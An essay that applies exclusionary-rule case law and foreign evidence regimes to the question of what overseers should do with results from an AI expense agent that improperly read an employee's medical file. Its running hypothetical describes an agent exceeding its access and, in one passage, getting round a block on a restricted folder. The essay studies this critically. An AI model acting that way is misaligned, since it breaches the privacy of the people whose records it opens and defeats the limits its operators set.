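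In June 2026 six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search. They left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, and did not review the good-faith ruling. Alito, dissenting, put Chatrie's chances of suppressing the evidence at "virtually zero". The UNC School of Government, in *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), also expects the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply. In October the Fourth Circuit set the case for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). By December the focus there was on the warrant, as the title of Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026) indicates.

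Alito called the decision advisory because it would not change the outcome for Chatrie. Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that *Leon* itself lets courts decide whether a search was unlawful before they consider good faith, partly to guide officers in future. The same order suits an overseer. If the company keeps the flag because its mistake was honest, it should still record that the agent's access to the medical file was improper. It then can't claim an honest mistake if the same access happens again.

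Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noticed a fault in the warrant's drafting. Under the warrant, officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" of phones, but it gave no criteria for doing so. Officers at first asked for the fuller data on all 19 users, and the U.S. Supreme Court record shows that they narrowed the request only because Google insisted. Agent instructions often have the same fault. An instruction to "try to open only the files you need" leaves the agent to decide how to limit its own access.

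Good faith can excuse relying on a defective permission, but not exceeding a valid one. In *United States v. Ray*, Navy investigators had a warrant to seize a sailor's phone but not to search it. They searched it anyway and found child sexual abuse material. The Fourth Circuit (2025) upheld suppression because the warrant was sound and the investigators had gone beyond it. So if the company had told its agent to use only receipts and the ledger, it could not call the use of the medical file an honest mistake merely because the credential worked.

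### Whose good faith counts

At least three parties could be at fault in the expense case: the model that opened the file, the operator (the company that ran the agent), and the developer that built it.

Judges apply an objective standard to police, considering what a reasonably well-trained officer would have known rather than what the officer was actually thinking. The same test can be applied to a model without settling whether models have intentions. An overseer can consider whether a competently built agent with the same instructions and file labels would have stayed out of the folder. If the folder was labelled as restricted medical records, the agent should have stayed out.

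The operator should still be accountable for its own conduct even if the model is not at fault. Under White's opinion in *Leon*, an officer cannot obtain a warrant on a plainly inadequate application and then have unwitting colleagues carry out the search, because judges also examine the conduct of whoever obtained the warrant. By the same reasoning, a company cannot issue an unlimited credential and then excuse itself because the agent that used it had no information about the problem.

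The company also has no equivalent of the neutral judge in *Leon*, since it wrote the permission itself and benefits from a broad one. *Herring* is a closer comparison because the error there occurred within law enforcement, but that error was one clerk's failure to update one record. A faulty agent configuration causes the same error on every claim in every batch, so negligence that would be isolated in a person becomes recurring within an afternoon.

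The developer may be the only party at fault, for instance if it tells customers in its installation guide to grant full access and gives no warning. Discarding the customer's results would then affect the developer only indirectly, through lost sales.

On balance, the operator's good faith should decide whether the operator keeps the result, because the operator benefits from it. The agent's conduct matters for a different decision, whether to retrain the agent or count the run as a failure. The two decisions can lead to different outcomes, for example if the company had properly blocked the medical folder and the agent found a way round the block. An overseer who looked only at the company's fault would keep the flag, but it would be reckless to score that run as a success.

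### What the broken rule was for

In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), Detroit police had a valid warrant to search Booker Hudson's home for drugs and guns. They announced themselves but waited only three to five seconds before walking in, which broke the rule that officers must knock and give occupants a reasonable time to answer. They found drugs and a loaded gun.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, refused to exclude the evidence. He argued that the violation had not caused the police to find it, since they would have carried out the search anyway. He also argued that exclusion makes sense only if it serves the interest behind the broken rule. The knock-and-announce rule protects people from violence by startled occupants, protects doors from damage, and gives residents a moment to compose themselves. It has never protected an interest in hiding evidence that a warrant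 describes. Breyer, dissenting, thought that police would ignore the rule if they faced no consequences for breaking it, and doubted that civil lawsuits would deter them.

For agents, this means discarding a result only if the broken rule exists to keep that kind of information out of that kind of decision. If the agent read the receipts outside its approved hours, or failed to write a required log entry, the company should fix the fault and keep the result. The confidentiality rule for medical files is different because it exists solely to keep information about hospital stays from people who don't need to know it. The company therefore can't use *Hudson* to justify keeping the flag.

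The test is hard to apply because many access rules have more than one purpose. A company may cap the number of records an agent can open to save computing costs, to limit the damage from a stolen credential, and to protect privacy. An overseer who wants to keep a result will tend to focus on the computing costs. Writing down the purposes of each rule when the company adopts it would help.

### Excluded evidence as a check on lying

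Evidence excluded from the prosecution's main case can sometimes still be used to test a defendant's testimony. In *Harris v. New York* (1971), prosecutors charged Viven Harris with selling heroin to an undercover officer. Police had questioned him without proper *Miranda* warnings, so the prosecution could not use his answers to prove the sale. Harris then testified that he had sold baking powder. The prosecutor confronted him with his earlier answers, and the trial judge told jurors to use them only to assess whether he was truthful. The Supreme Court allowed this, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the protection in *Miranda* was not a licence to commit perjury. The Court had long allowed a similar use of unlawfully seized objects, but it does not allow it for coerced confessions.

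*James v. Illinois* (1990) shows a limit to this. Detectives arrested Darryl James without probable cause the day after a fatal shooting. He told them that he had just changed his hair from reddish-brown to black to alter his appearance, but the trial judge suppressed the statement. Eyewitnesses testified that the gunman had reddish hair. A family friend testified for the defence that James's hair had been black on the day of the shooting, and the prosecution used his suppressed statement to contradict her.

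The Supreme Court held, by five to four, that prosecutors could not use unlawfully obtained evidence to contradict defence witnesses other than the defendant. Defendants can keep such evidence out by not lying, but they cannot fully control what a friend will say on the stand. If the evidence could be used against every defence witness, defendants would hesitate to call witnesses, and police would have more to gain from obtaining evidence unlawfully.

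Suppose the company withdraws its flag, pays the claim, and later asks every employee to confirm last month's expenses. The employee replies with a detailed account of the dinner. Following *Harris*, an auditor could use the hospital record to decide whether to believe that account, but not as proof in a new charge of fraud. If a colleague writes in to support the story, the auditor could not, following *James*, use the record to discredit the colleague.

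The *Harris* rule works here only for statements that people make after the overseer has excluded the result, in answer to questions that were not based on it. An expense claim is itself a statement that the dinner took place. If that were enough to let the company use the medical file to contradict the claim, it could always do so, and the exclusion would have no effect.

Limited use is less troublesome when it has nothing to do with the employee, because the medical record is then not used against them. The company's security staff need the flag and the log to see how the agent got into the folder, and an evaluator can use a tainted run to disprove a vendor's claim that its agent never goes outside its assigned files.

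### Who may object

In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), police stopped a car after a robbery and found rifle shells in the locked glove compartment and a sawn-off rifle under a seat. The passengers wanted the evidence excluded, but they did not own the car and did not claim the rifle or the shells. The Supreme Court held that they could not object, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal and the search had not invaded their privacy. Justice White, dissenting, warned that the Court had declared "open season" on cars carrying more than one person.

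In a starker example from *Leon*, Burbank police found large quantities of drugs in a condominium, among other places. The trial judge ruled that none of the defendants could challenge the condominium search because none had a legitimate expectation of privacy there, although the same defective warrant covered it.

Investigators can deliberately exploit this gap. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), a private investigator working with the tax authorities took a Bahamian banker's briefcase from a Miami apartment while his associate had dinner with the banker, and agents photographed about 400 documents. The trial court found that the government had advised its agents that they could unlawfully search one person to get evidence against another. The Supreme Court still admitted the evidence against one of the bank's customers because the briefcase did not belong to that customer.

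An agent with wide access can do the same thing without anyone planning it, by reading one employee's file to check another's claim. If the company discards a result only when the file's owner complains, it will keep most such results, because the owner usually doesn't know the agent opened the file and has no reason to help a colleague. As with the colleague in the *Wong Sun* example, that makes little sense if the aim is to stop the company from gaining by the breach, and an overseer with that aim should exclude the result without waiting for anyone to object.

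### Compelled testimony, and people who have merely heard it

American courts are strictest about testimony that the government has forced a witness to give. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to incriminate themselves, but prosecutors can override the refusal by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this immunity only has to bar the government from using the testimony and anything derived from it. The Court rejected the argument, made by witnesses who had refused to answer a grand jury, that only complete immunity from prosecution could replace their right to silence. In any later prosecution, the government has to prove that all its evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, doubted that this would work, since only the government knows how it built its case and even an honest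 prosecutor may not know what every investigator heard.

*United States v. North*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington in 1990, shows how demanding the burden can be. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in July 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, in hearings shown on national television. The prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had and avoided all coverage of the testimony. A jury convicted North on three counts, but the appeals court set the convictions aside because several witnesses had watched him testify. His account could have refreshed their memories or changed what they said, even if no prosecutor had heard it.

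The court ordered the trial judge to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, "line-by-line and item-by-item". The government could meet its burden by showing that a witness had never been exposed to North's testimony, or that the witness's evidence was on record before the exposure. On remand, the former national security adviser Robert McFarlane said that North's testimony had coloured his own, and the charges were dismissed in 1991. A federal appeals court in New York reached a similar result in *United States v. Allen* (2017), where a key witness against two former bank traders had read testimony that a British regulator had compelled from them.

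Under this approach, exposure is enough to shift the burden. Once an auditor has seen the hospital date, the company has to prove that the date did not affect the auditor's view of the receipt. *North* requires a record from before the exposure, and doesn't require the company to show how well people can set such knowledge aside, which is a question for experiments. With an agent, the company could save its conclusions on all 400 claims before it opens the first personnel file, or use a second reviewer who never sees the flag.

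*Kastigar* may be a better model for the medical-leave file than any of the search cases, because the company required the employee to hand over a medical certificate as a condition of leave. In return, the law required the company to keep the certificate confidential. This resembles an immunity order, under which a person gives up information under pressure on condition that it serves only one purpose. The pressure on the employee is milder than a threat of jail, but people would still have reason to withhold or blur medical details if an expenses program could act on them, and the leave system depends on candour. A company that has obtained data on such terms ought to show a wholly independent source for the result before keeping it, whether or not it acted in good faith.

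### Systems that grade the remedy

Section 24(2) of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms requires judges to exclude evidence obtained in a way that infringed a Charter right if admitting it would, in all the circumstances, bring the administration of justice into disrepute. In *R v Grant* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada grouped those circumstances under three headings: how serious the state's misconduct was, how much it affected the accused's protected interests, and how much society gains from a trial on the merits.

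Toronto police had stopped Donnohue Grant on the street, surrounded him and asked whether he had anything he shouldn't. He said he had a gun. The Court held that the officers had detained him arbitrarily and denied him his right to a lawyer, but it admitted the gun because the law on when a street encounter becomes a detention was unclear and the officers' mistake was understandable. On the same day, in *R v Harrison*, it excluded 35 kilograms of cocaine. An officer had pulled over a rental car for lacking a front licence plate, and continued the stop after realising that the car came from a province that does not require one. He later gave misleading testimony about the stop. The cocaine was evidence as reliable as the gun, and the charge was serious, but the Court excluded the drugs to avoid appearing to condone the officer's conduct.

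An overseer who applied the Canadian test to the restaurant claim would probably discard the flag. Reading a medical file is a serious intrusion, the company was at best careless, and it stands to lose only the cost of one dinner. If an agent reconciling pharmacy invoices had improperly opened the same file and noticed a dangerous combination of drugs, the third heading would count for much more and the overseer should keep the result. The drawback of this flexibility is that two sensible overseers may disagree about the same case.

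In England and Wales, section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 emphasises the fairness of the trial, letting judges refuse prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. In *R v Khan*, police fixed a listening device to a house in Sheffield, and the recording was in effect the whole case against a heroin importer. The House of Lords upheld its admission in 1996. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2000 that the recording had violated Khan's right to privacy but that the trial was fair, partly because he had been able to challenge the recording's authenticity and use. An equivalent rule for agents would keep a tainted output as long as the person affected can see it and respond to it. This protects that person against a wrong decision but does little about the intrusion.

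English law treats confessions more strictly. Under section 76 of the same Act, judges must exclude even a true confession unless the prosecution proves that the police did not obtain it by oppression or in circumstances likely to make it unreliable. But facts that police discovered because of the confession stay admissible. Under this rule, the expense company would discard the flag but keep the time sheet it led to, which is the two-step use that Holmes rejected in 1920.

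Article 359a of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure sets out a scale of remedies for irreparable breaches of procedure in a criminal investigation. The judge may reduce the sentence in proportion to the seriousness of the breach, exclude the evidence or, in the worst cases, bar the prosecution. In choosing, the judge considers the interest that the broken rule serves, the seriousness of the breach and the harm it caused. Judges can also simply state that a breach occurred, and the Dutch Supreme Court has told them not to impose a heavier remedy where a lighter one is enough.

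Sentence reduction is a kind of discount that the American cases hardly recognise. The judge gives the evidence its full weight, convicts, and then reduces the sentence because of what the state did. This solves a problem with giving tainted outputs "less weight". The hospital record is excellent evidence, and an overseer who pretends to be only 60% sure of it misdescribes the facts. It is more honest to accept that the dinner never took place, refuse the claim, and reduce the penalty, perhaps by giving a warning where the company would normally suspend the employee's expense card.

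The method works only if there is a penalty to reduce. If the company was only ever going to refuse payment, it would have to offer compensation instead. Like exclusion, the method also does not help the honest colleague whose medical file the agent opened.

Germany combines weighing with absolute bans. Section 136a of its Code of Criminal Procedure forbids judges to use statements that investigators obtained by ill-treatment, exhaustion, deception or similar means, even if the accused consents to their use. For most other breaches, judges weigh the interest in prosecution against the individual's rights. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court let tax investigators base a search warrant on data that an employee had copied from a Liechtenstein bank and the German intelligence service had bought. But judges must exclude evidence from the core of private life without any weighing. In 2005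 the Federal Court of Justice refused to use a recording of a murder suspect talking to himself in a hospital room, although a judge had authorised the bug.

A company could adopt the same structure by always discarding outputs that used a few listed sources, such as medical notes and messages between employees and their lawyers, and weighing all other cases. The list should be short, because the company would have to discard even an output that could prevent an accident.

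The hardest European case is *Gäfgen v Germany*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2010. Magnus Gäfgen had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt. Police thought the boy might still be alive, and a detective threatened Gäfgen with severe pain on a senior officer's orders. Gäfgen then told police where the body was. The German trial court excluded everything he had said under the threat, but admitted the body and the tyre tracks that his statements had led police to. Gäfgen confessed again at trial and received a life sentence.

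The Grand Chamber held that the threat was inhuman treatment, but not torture. A trial is automatically unfair if the court uses a statement obtained through either kind of abuse, or physical evidence obtained through torture. If the physical evidence came from inhuman treatment, fairness depends on whether it affected the verdict. The judges found, by eleven votes to six, that it had not, because the conviction rested on the new confession and the German court had used the physical evidence only to check it. The dissenters thought this was unrealistic because Gäfgen confessed after the court had already agreed to consider the body as evidence, so it was hard to say that the earlier threat no longer mattered.

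The majority's distinction would let an overseer keep a decision that rests on clean grounds even if the file also contains a tainted output that confirms it. The dissenters give a good reason to be wary of this distinction, which is that an employee who knows the company has already seen the hospital record has little reason not to admit the false claim.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of burden often decides a case before anyone weighs anything, and the systems differ more on this than their general principles suggest.

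| Rule | Who must persuade the court | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith (*Leon*) | The prosecution | The officers' reliance was objectively reasonable |
| Personal rights (*Rakas*) | The person objecting | The search violated that person's own rights |
| Immunity (*Kastigar*, *North*) | The prosecution | More likely than not, all its evidence is independent of the testimony |
| Canada, section 24(2) | The accused | More likely than not, admission would bring justice into disrepute |
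| England, section 76 | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt, no oppression or unreliable circumstances |
| England, section 78 | Neither side formally | The judge forms a view on fairness |
| Netherlands, article 359a | The defence must make the argument | What the breach was, what harm it did and which remedy should follow |

The Canadian and Dutch arrangements rely on a defence lawyer who can read the police file and question the officers. An employee facing an expense agent has no such help. A company that borrows the three headings from *Grant* or the Dutch scale of remedies should therefore keep the burden of proof on itself, as in *Brown* and *Nix*.

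## The deterrence argument and its critics

American courts now justify excluding evidence almost entirely by the effect on future searches. In *Elkins v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court stopped federal prosecutors from using evidence that state police had seized unlawfully. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the exclusionary rule is "calculated to prevent, not to repair", and that it works by "removing the incentive to disregard" the Constitution.

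*Elkins* gave a second reason, which Stewart called the imperative of judicial integrity. He drew it largely from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Federal agents had tapped the telephones of a bootlegging ring in Seattle, although wiretapping was a crime in Washington State. The majority admitted the recorded conversations because the agents had not trespassed on anyone's property. Brandeis thought that a court that accepts the proceeds of an official's crime takes part in the crime, and that a government that breaks the law teaches its citizens to do the same.

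A third rationale is that exclusion puts the victim back where they were before the search. In *Weeks*, a man wanted his papers returned. Dripps (2010) explains in *The 'New' Exclusionary Rule Debate* that courts in the early cases treated a search as a trespass and tried to undo it.

In *United States v. Calandra* (1974), the Court called the exclusionary rule a judge-made remedy that works through deterrence, not a personal right of the person searched. Hauptman, in *What Remains of the Exclusionary Rule?*, describes how the rule's other rationales then gave way to a weighing of costs and benefits. The good-faith exception in *Leon* rests on that weighing.

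Dripps, a law professor, thinks the Court was right to drop the other two rationales. To argue against restoration, he imagines a drunk driver who hits another car and finds in its boot his own television, which the other man has just stolen. The drunk driver owes the burglar compensation for his injuries but still gets the television back. To argue against the integrity rationale, he imagines that a court suppresses drugs found on a man, who a year later buys more from an undercover agent and pleads entrapment. Dripps sees no good reason to stop prosecutors from mentioning the first drugs, since they already lost one case over them.

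In the expense case, restoration would put the employee back where they were before the agent opened the medical file. Nobody had approved the claim at that point, so the restoration argument supports checking it again without the file, not paying it automatically. Under the integrity argument, an overseer would refuse to sign off on the flag even if the refusal deterred nobody. This argument is more persuasive for a tax office or a court, which claims authority to enforce the law against others, than for a payroll department.

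### What a breach is worth

A small calculation shows how much of the incentive each response removes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose the company gains V from catching a false claim. An agent that uses only the receipts and the ledger catches it with probability q, and an agent that also reads medical files always catches it. An overseer detects the improper access with probability d and may then impose a separate penalty F, such as a fine. The company's gain from the breach is its expected payoff with the medical files minus qV, its expected payoff without them.

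If the overseer keeps tainted results, the company gets V whether or not anyone detects the breach, and it pays F with probability d. Its gain is V − dF − qV, or (1−q)V − dF.

Suppose exclusion only puts the company back where lawful work would have left it, which is worth qV on average. The company still gets V if the breach goes undetected and qV on average if the overseer detects it, so it expects (1−d)V + dqV − dF. Subtracting the qV it could expect from lawful work gives the expected gain from the breach, (1−d)(1−q)V − dF.

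Under full exclusion, the company gets nothing when the overseer detects the breach, even if lawful work would have caught the claim. Its expected payoff from the breach is (1−d)V − dF. Subtracting qV, the expected payoff from lawful work, gives the company's expected gain from breaching, (1−d−q)V − dF.

The table uses V = $100, q = 0.8 and d = 0.3.

| Response to a detected breach | Gain from the breach | With F = 0 | With F = $50 |
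|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the result | (1−q)V − dF | $20 | $5 |
| Restore the lawful position | (1−d)(1−q)V − dF | $14 | −$1 |
| Full exclusion | (1−d−q)V − dF | −$10 | −$25 |

Without a separate penalty, restoring the lawful position still leaves the company with a gain if some breaches go undetected and the lawful route might have failed. Restoration puts the violator in the "same position" described in *Nix* only in the cases that come to light. Standen (2000) argues in *The Exclusionary Rule and Damages* that if many violations go undetected, the penalty for the rest has to exceed what the violator gained from them. Here the breach adds $20 and the overseer detects 30% of breaches, so the company has to lose about $67 each time it is caught. Restoration takes back $20 of that, so the penalty would need to be about $47.

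Full exclusion deters in this example because it takes away more than the breach added. The company also loses the $80 it would have expected from lawful work. Restoring the lawful position and adding an $80 fine would have the same effect, as would keeping the result and imposing a $100 fine. An overseer who cares only about deterrence therefore has no reason to insist on full exclusion, as long as someone actually collects the fine.

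Full exclusion deters companies much less when the lawful route is poor, which is also when they gain most from reading medical files. With no separate penalty, exclusion removes the gain only if d and q add up to at least 1. If the receipts and the ledger would catch only one false claim in five, the gains in the F = 0 column become $80, $56 and $50.

The calculation assumes that the company compares these amounts before it acts. But many breaches are careless, and the company then gains mostly the time it saved by not restricting a credential. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the employee, which affects whether the breach was wrong but not whether the company profited from it.

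### True evidence and undeserved windfalls

The most common complaint about the exclusionary rule is that it discards the truth and lets guilty people benefit. Amar (2016) objects in *The Court after Scalia* that it makes courts "toss out undeniably reliable evidence". He also argues that it has no basis in the Constitution's text or early history. Of his two objections, only the one about reliability is relevant to a company's expense policy.

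Dripps replies that critics blame the remedy for a loss that the right itself causes. If the police had obeyed the Fourth Amendment, they would not have had the evidence either. Any equally effective sanction would lead to the same loss, because it would prevent the unlawful searches. Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages* (2009) similarly argues that large damages awards would cut police budgets and so let more criminals escape.

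This reply holds only if lawful work would have failed. If the receipts and the ledger would have exposed the false claim, full exclusion gives the employee money they would not have received from a company that respected their privacy. Otherwise, the employee is no better off than if the company had behaved properly. With q at 0.8, the complaint about windfalls is justified in about four detected cases out of five. Re-runs can help a company tell the two kinds of case apart. For agents, then, the complaint counts against full exclusion but not against restoring the lawful position.

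Another complaint is that exclusion punishes too heavily. In *Excessive Sanctions for Governmental Misconduct in Criminal Cases*, Posner (1982) gives the example of a search that does $100 of harm and produces evidence needed for a conviction that society values at $10,000. Suppressing the evidence is in effect a $10,000 fine for $100 of harm, and Posner expects police to respond by avoiding lawful searches that a court might mistakenly find unlawful.

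Stuntz (1997), in *The Virtues and Vices of the Exclusionary Rule*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Police officers earn a salary, so they gain little from one more lawful search. The line between a good search and an unlawful one can be very fine, and if officers risked a large personal loss whenever they crossed it, they would search less. Exclusion avoids this problem because it takes from the officer only "the very thing he gained."

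The two disagree because Posner measures the sanction against the victim's loss, while Stuntz measures it against the violator's gain. Posner's measure makes sense if the police may search whenever the benefits exceed the harm. Dripps rejects that premise, since the Fourth Amendment does not let the government break into houses and pay for the damage afterwards. Posner had moved closer to this view by 1999, when he noted that any substitute sanction that worked would also leave the police without the evidence. Similarly, the rule on medical-leave files does not let an employer use a diagnosis to check a restaurant bill, even if the employer is willing to pay for the violation.

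Overdeterrence in the narrower sense, where people give up lawful conduct for fear of a mistaken ruling, is still a risk. In the invented example, suppose the company is considering a lawful but unusual check of time sheets that would raise its chance of catching a false claim from 80% to 100%. Let e be the chance that an overseer wrongly treats this check as a breach. If the overseer only restores the lawful position, the check is worth $20 × (1−e), so the company always has some reason to make it. Under full exclusion the check is worth $20 − $100e, so the company gives it up once e passes 20%. Stuntz is therefore right about a remedy that takes back only the gain, but full exclusion takes back more than the gain whenever there was a good lawful route.

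The right sanction for an agent depends on how clear the access rule is. If a folder is labelled as restricted medical records, overseers will rarely mistake lawful access for a breach, so a heavy sanction does little unintended harm. If nobody forbade the access but a careful professional would have asked first, mistakes are more likely, and the overseer should take back only what the agent gained.

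### People the rule does not help or does not reach

Excluding evidence does not help people who were searched and had nothing incriminating, because there is no evidence to exclude. Stuntz gives the example of Rodney King, whom Los Angeles police officers beat in 1991. They were not looking for evidence, so the exclusionary rule gave them no reason to hold back. He thinks this has distorted the law, which covers searches of glove compartments and paper bags in great detail but has few rules about the use of force. In *The law and economics of the exclusionary rule*, Jacobi builds a formal model of police incentives and finds that the rule does little to discourage officers from harassing ordinary citizens.

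Supporters reply that deterrence also protects innocent people, because police who expect to lose evidence from unlawful searches will make fewer of them. *In Defense of the Search and Seizure Exclusionary Rule* (Kamisar, 2003) also points out that no supporter ever proposed using exclusion alone. Police departments could always have disciplined officers for fruitless searches as well, but they seldom did.

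The problem is worse with agents because they search so many people. If the expense agent opens 400 employees' medical files to find one false claim, discarding the flag helps the employee who made the claim but does nothing for the other 399. However, the access log lists all 400, a record police departments rarely have, so the company can easily notify each of them. It should do so even if it discards the flag.

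A related criticism is that exclusion punishes the wrong person. Dallin Oaks, then a law professor, argued in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (1970) that the immediate loss falls on the prosecutor, who usually has no control over the officer. Oaks added that much police work never aims at a conviction, so the threat of losing a conviction does not affect it. Slobogin, in *Why Liberals Should Chuck the Exclusionary Rule*, uses theories of behaviour and motivation to argue that the rule cannot deter individual officers from most unlawful searches and is also poor at changing departments. Calabresi (2003), in *The Exclusionary Rule*, describes a "cowboy" officer who makes the arrest, enjoys the publicity, and blames the judge when the suspect goes free.

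Kamisar answers that a police organisation can respond to the exclusionary rule even if a reckless officer doesn't. After the Supreme Court extended the rule to the states in 1961, New York's police commissioner had to retrain the whole force, from top administrators to foot patrolmen. The same constitutional limits had applied before then, but the department had taken little notice of them while courts still admitted illegally obtained evidence. The retraining shows that a large organisation can react to the threat of losing evidence, but not how much its officers' conduct improved, which field studies would have to measure.

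### Pressure on judges, and the case for damages

Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, thinks the exclusionary rule has done more than anything else to shrink the right to privacy. In a borderline case, ruling that a search was unreasonable may free someone who is plainly guilty of a serious crime, so judges tend to call the search reasonable. That decision then becomes the starting point for the next borderline case. He believes the same pressure leads judges to accept police testimony they suspect is false.

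His alternative resembles the Dutch practice of reducing the sentence. At a hearing after conviction, the judge would set the reduction according to whether the police were negligent, grossly negligent or wilful. This would give defendants a reason to report misconduct. The officers would face a separate punishment based on the same three degrees of fault.

Kamisar doubts that police would care whether a convict serves four years or five, so the deterrence would have to come from punishing officers directly. He expects officers to lie at least as readily to save their jobs as to save a conviction. He also argues that any sanction strong enough to work would pressure judges to narrow the right. This last argument is only partly correct, because a fine that left the conviction in place would give judges some reason to side with the police, but less than they have when ruling against the police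 would free a dangerous person.

The pressure to find no breach could be stronger inside a company, because the overseer often works for the organisation that wants the result. An overseer who knows that finding a breach will void a batch of 400 claims has a reason to decide that the medical folder was within the agent's task. If the agent has found a dangerous drug interaction instead of a false dinner claim, almost anyone would feel the pressure. It would be weaker if one person decided whether there was a breach and another, with several remedies available, decided what to do with the result.

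Slobogin would replace exclusion with monetary remedies. Vanderbilt Law School's *How to Hold Police and Criminals Accountable* describes his more recent proposal, a system of administrative penalties meant to discourage unlawful street stops and encourage better training. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Replacing the Exclusionary Rule With Something Better* favours making police departments compensate guilty and innocent people alike, on the view that supervisors influence officers more than judges do. Standen argues on economic grounds that exclusion takes from the police only what they gained, and he thinks unlawful searches usually do more harm than the evidence is worth. A remedy that matches the harm would therefore deter more, and it would also cover searches that find nothing.

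The main objection to damages is that they have seldom worked in practice. Calabresi thinks jurors rarely identify with a criminal who sues the police, and award little even when they find for one. Dripps sees no reliable way to set the amount, since low awards let police break the law for little money and high ones discourage good policing. Stuntz worries that a town would reduce its liability by sending fewer police to poor neighbourhoods, much as it might close a public swimming pool after being sued. Kamisar fears a system that exists only on paper. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to apply the exclusionary rule to deportation hearings, partly because the immigration service had its own scheme for punishing unlawful searches. Justice Byron White, dissenting, noted that the majority could not cite a single case in which the service had used it.

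Several of these difficulties would be smaller for AI agents. Penalties wouldn't depend on a jury sympathising with a criminal, and a contract or company policy could fix them in advance. Stuntz's argument about salaries is also weaker here. A company, unlike a patrol officer, keeps the benefits of its lawful work, so the risk of a fine for opening medical files is unlikely to make it stop checking expenses. But Kamisar's warning still applies. If the company sets the penalty, investigates itself and pays the fine to another of its own departments, F is close to zero in practice and the case for keeping tainted results fails.

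### Who is deterred when the violator is an agent

Deterrence requires someone who expects a loss and can change their behaviour to avoid it. A deployed model doesn't usually meet this condition. The weights that determine its behaviour normally stay fixed while it works, so deleting its flag doesn't change how it handles the next claim. If it has the same instructions and credential next month, it will open the medical files again. The criticism that excluding evidence doesn't affect the individual officer is debatable for police, but it is correct for a model like this.

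There are two main exceptions. A developer may train the next version of the model on records of discarded results, which can change the model's behaviour, though not necessarily as the developer intended. The company may also write the outcome into the agent's instructions or stored memory, but that works as a new instruction rather than a deterrent, and the company could have given it without discarding anything.

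Operators respond to lost work. The company decides which credential to issue, pays for the run and benefits from the flags, so a loss falls on the party that can prevent the next breach. That link is weaker in policing, where a prosecutor loses the case because of something an officer did. The company also faces the same choice in every batch, so small gains add up. A gain of $14 per claim comes to $14,000 over 1,000 claims like the one in the example, and that may be more than it costs to restrict the credential.

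Discarding an operator's results affects the developer only through complaints and lost sales. If many customers lose results, that may persuade the developer to ship safer default settings, but if an operator accepts the loss without complaining, the developer never hears of it. Where the product is at fault, a penalty or a duty to report the breach to the developer would do more than discarding one customer's results.

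The hardest problem is detection. Criminal defendants look for unlawful searches because they may go free if they find one, and Stuntz counts this as one of the rule's strengths. The expense employee can't do the same, because the company holds the log. The value of d therefore depends largely on the company, which would lose from a higher one. In the example with no separate penalty, each extra percentage point of detection costs the company nothing if the overseer keeps results, 20 cents per claim if the overseer restores the lawful position, and $1 under full exclusion. Full exclusion therefore gives the company five times as much reason to keep poor logs as restoration does. A fine also encourages poor logs, since a $50 penalty adds 50 cents to each figure. Calabresi's point about police lying applies here to record-keeping, and is a reason to have someone other than the operator hold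 the logs.

Dripps proposes a compromise that may suit agents better than police. After finding that evidence is tainted, the court would admit it if the police had taken adequate steps to prevent a repeat, and suppress it otherwise. He calls this "virtual deterrence" and concedes that it would be hard to monitor, because police might report ten hours of retraining that never took place. An overseer can check a repaired credential much more easily, by trying to open the medical folder with it. The overseer could hold back the flag until that attempt fails.

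This approach does little to prevent the first breach. The company should have restricted the credential at the start, so having to do it later costs almost nothing extra. In the calculation, F stays near zero and the company keeps a gain of nearly $20 per claim until somebody notices. An overseer who releases results after a repair would need to add a penalty for the period before the repair, which in the example is at least $67 for each breach detected.

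## Field studies of whether exclusion changes police conduct

The deterrence argument assumes that police behave differently when courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence. Researchers had one good opportunity to test this because, when the Supreme Court decided *Mapp v. Ohio* in June 1961, about half the states already excluded such evidence and the other half had to start at once.

### Arrests and warrants after *Mapp*

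In *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, Oaks (1970) examined twelve years of police records from Cincinnati, where *Mapp* changed the law. If officers had relied on unlawful searches and then stopped, arrests for offences usually discovered through searches should have fallen, but Oaks found no change in narcotics or weapons arrests that he could connect with the decision. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year before *Mapp* to 308 afterwards, but the police had been making fewer gambling raids each year since 1959.

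Cincinnati police also kept a property book that separated items seized as evidence from items simply confiscated. An officer who expects to lose in court can still confiscate a weapon and skip the prosecution, so a rise in confiscations would suggest that unlawful searches had continued for another purpose. Oaks found that weapons seizures stayed about the same and that confiscations of cards and dice fell from an average of 127 per half-year to 23. But he warned that officers could have disposed of items without entering them in the book.

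In *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*, Canon (1974) collected arrest figures for 14 cities because he thought one was too small a sample. Boston, Dayton, New Orleans and New York showed as little change as Cincinnati. In Baltimore, Buffalo and Philadelphia, arrests fell or stopped rising for most of the offences he tracked. Results in the other cities were mixed.

Baltimore's narcotics arrests fell from 502 in 1960 to 221 in 1961. This looks like the best evidence for deterrence, but unless the department's reporting year started later, the fall began before the Court announced *Mapp* on 19 June 1961. At the 1960 rate, Baltimore police would have made about 230 narcotics arrests by that date, more than they made in all of 1961. Maryland also already had a partial exclusionary rule.

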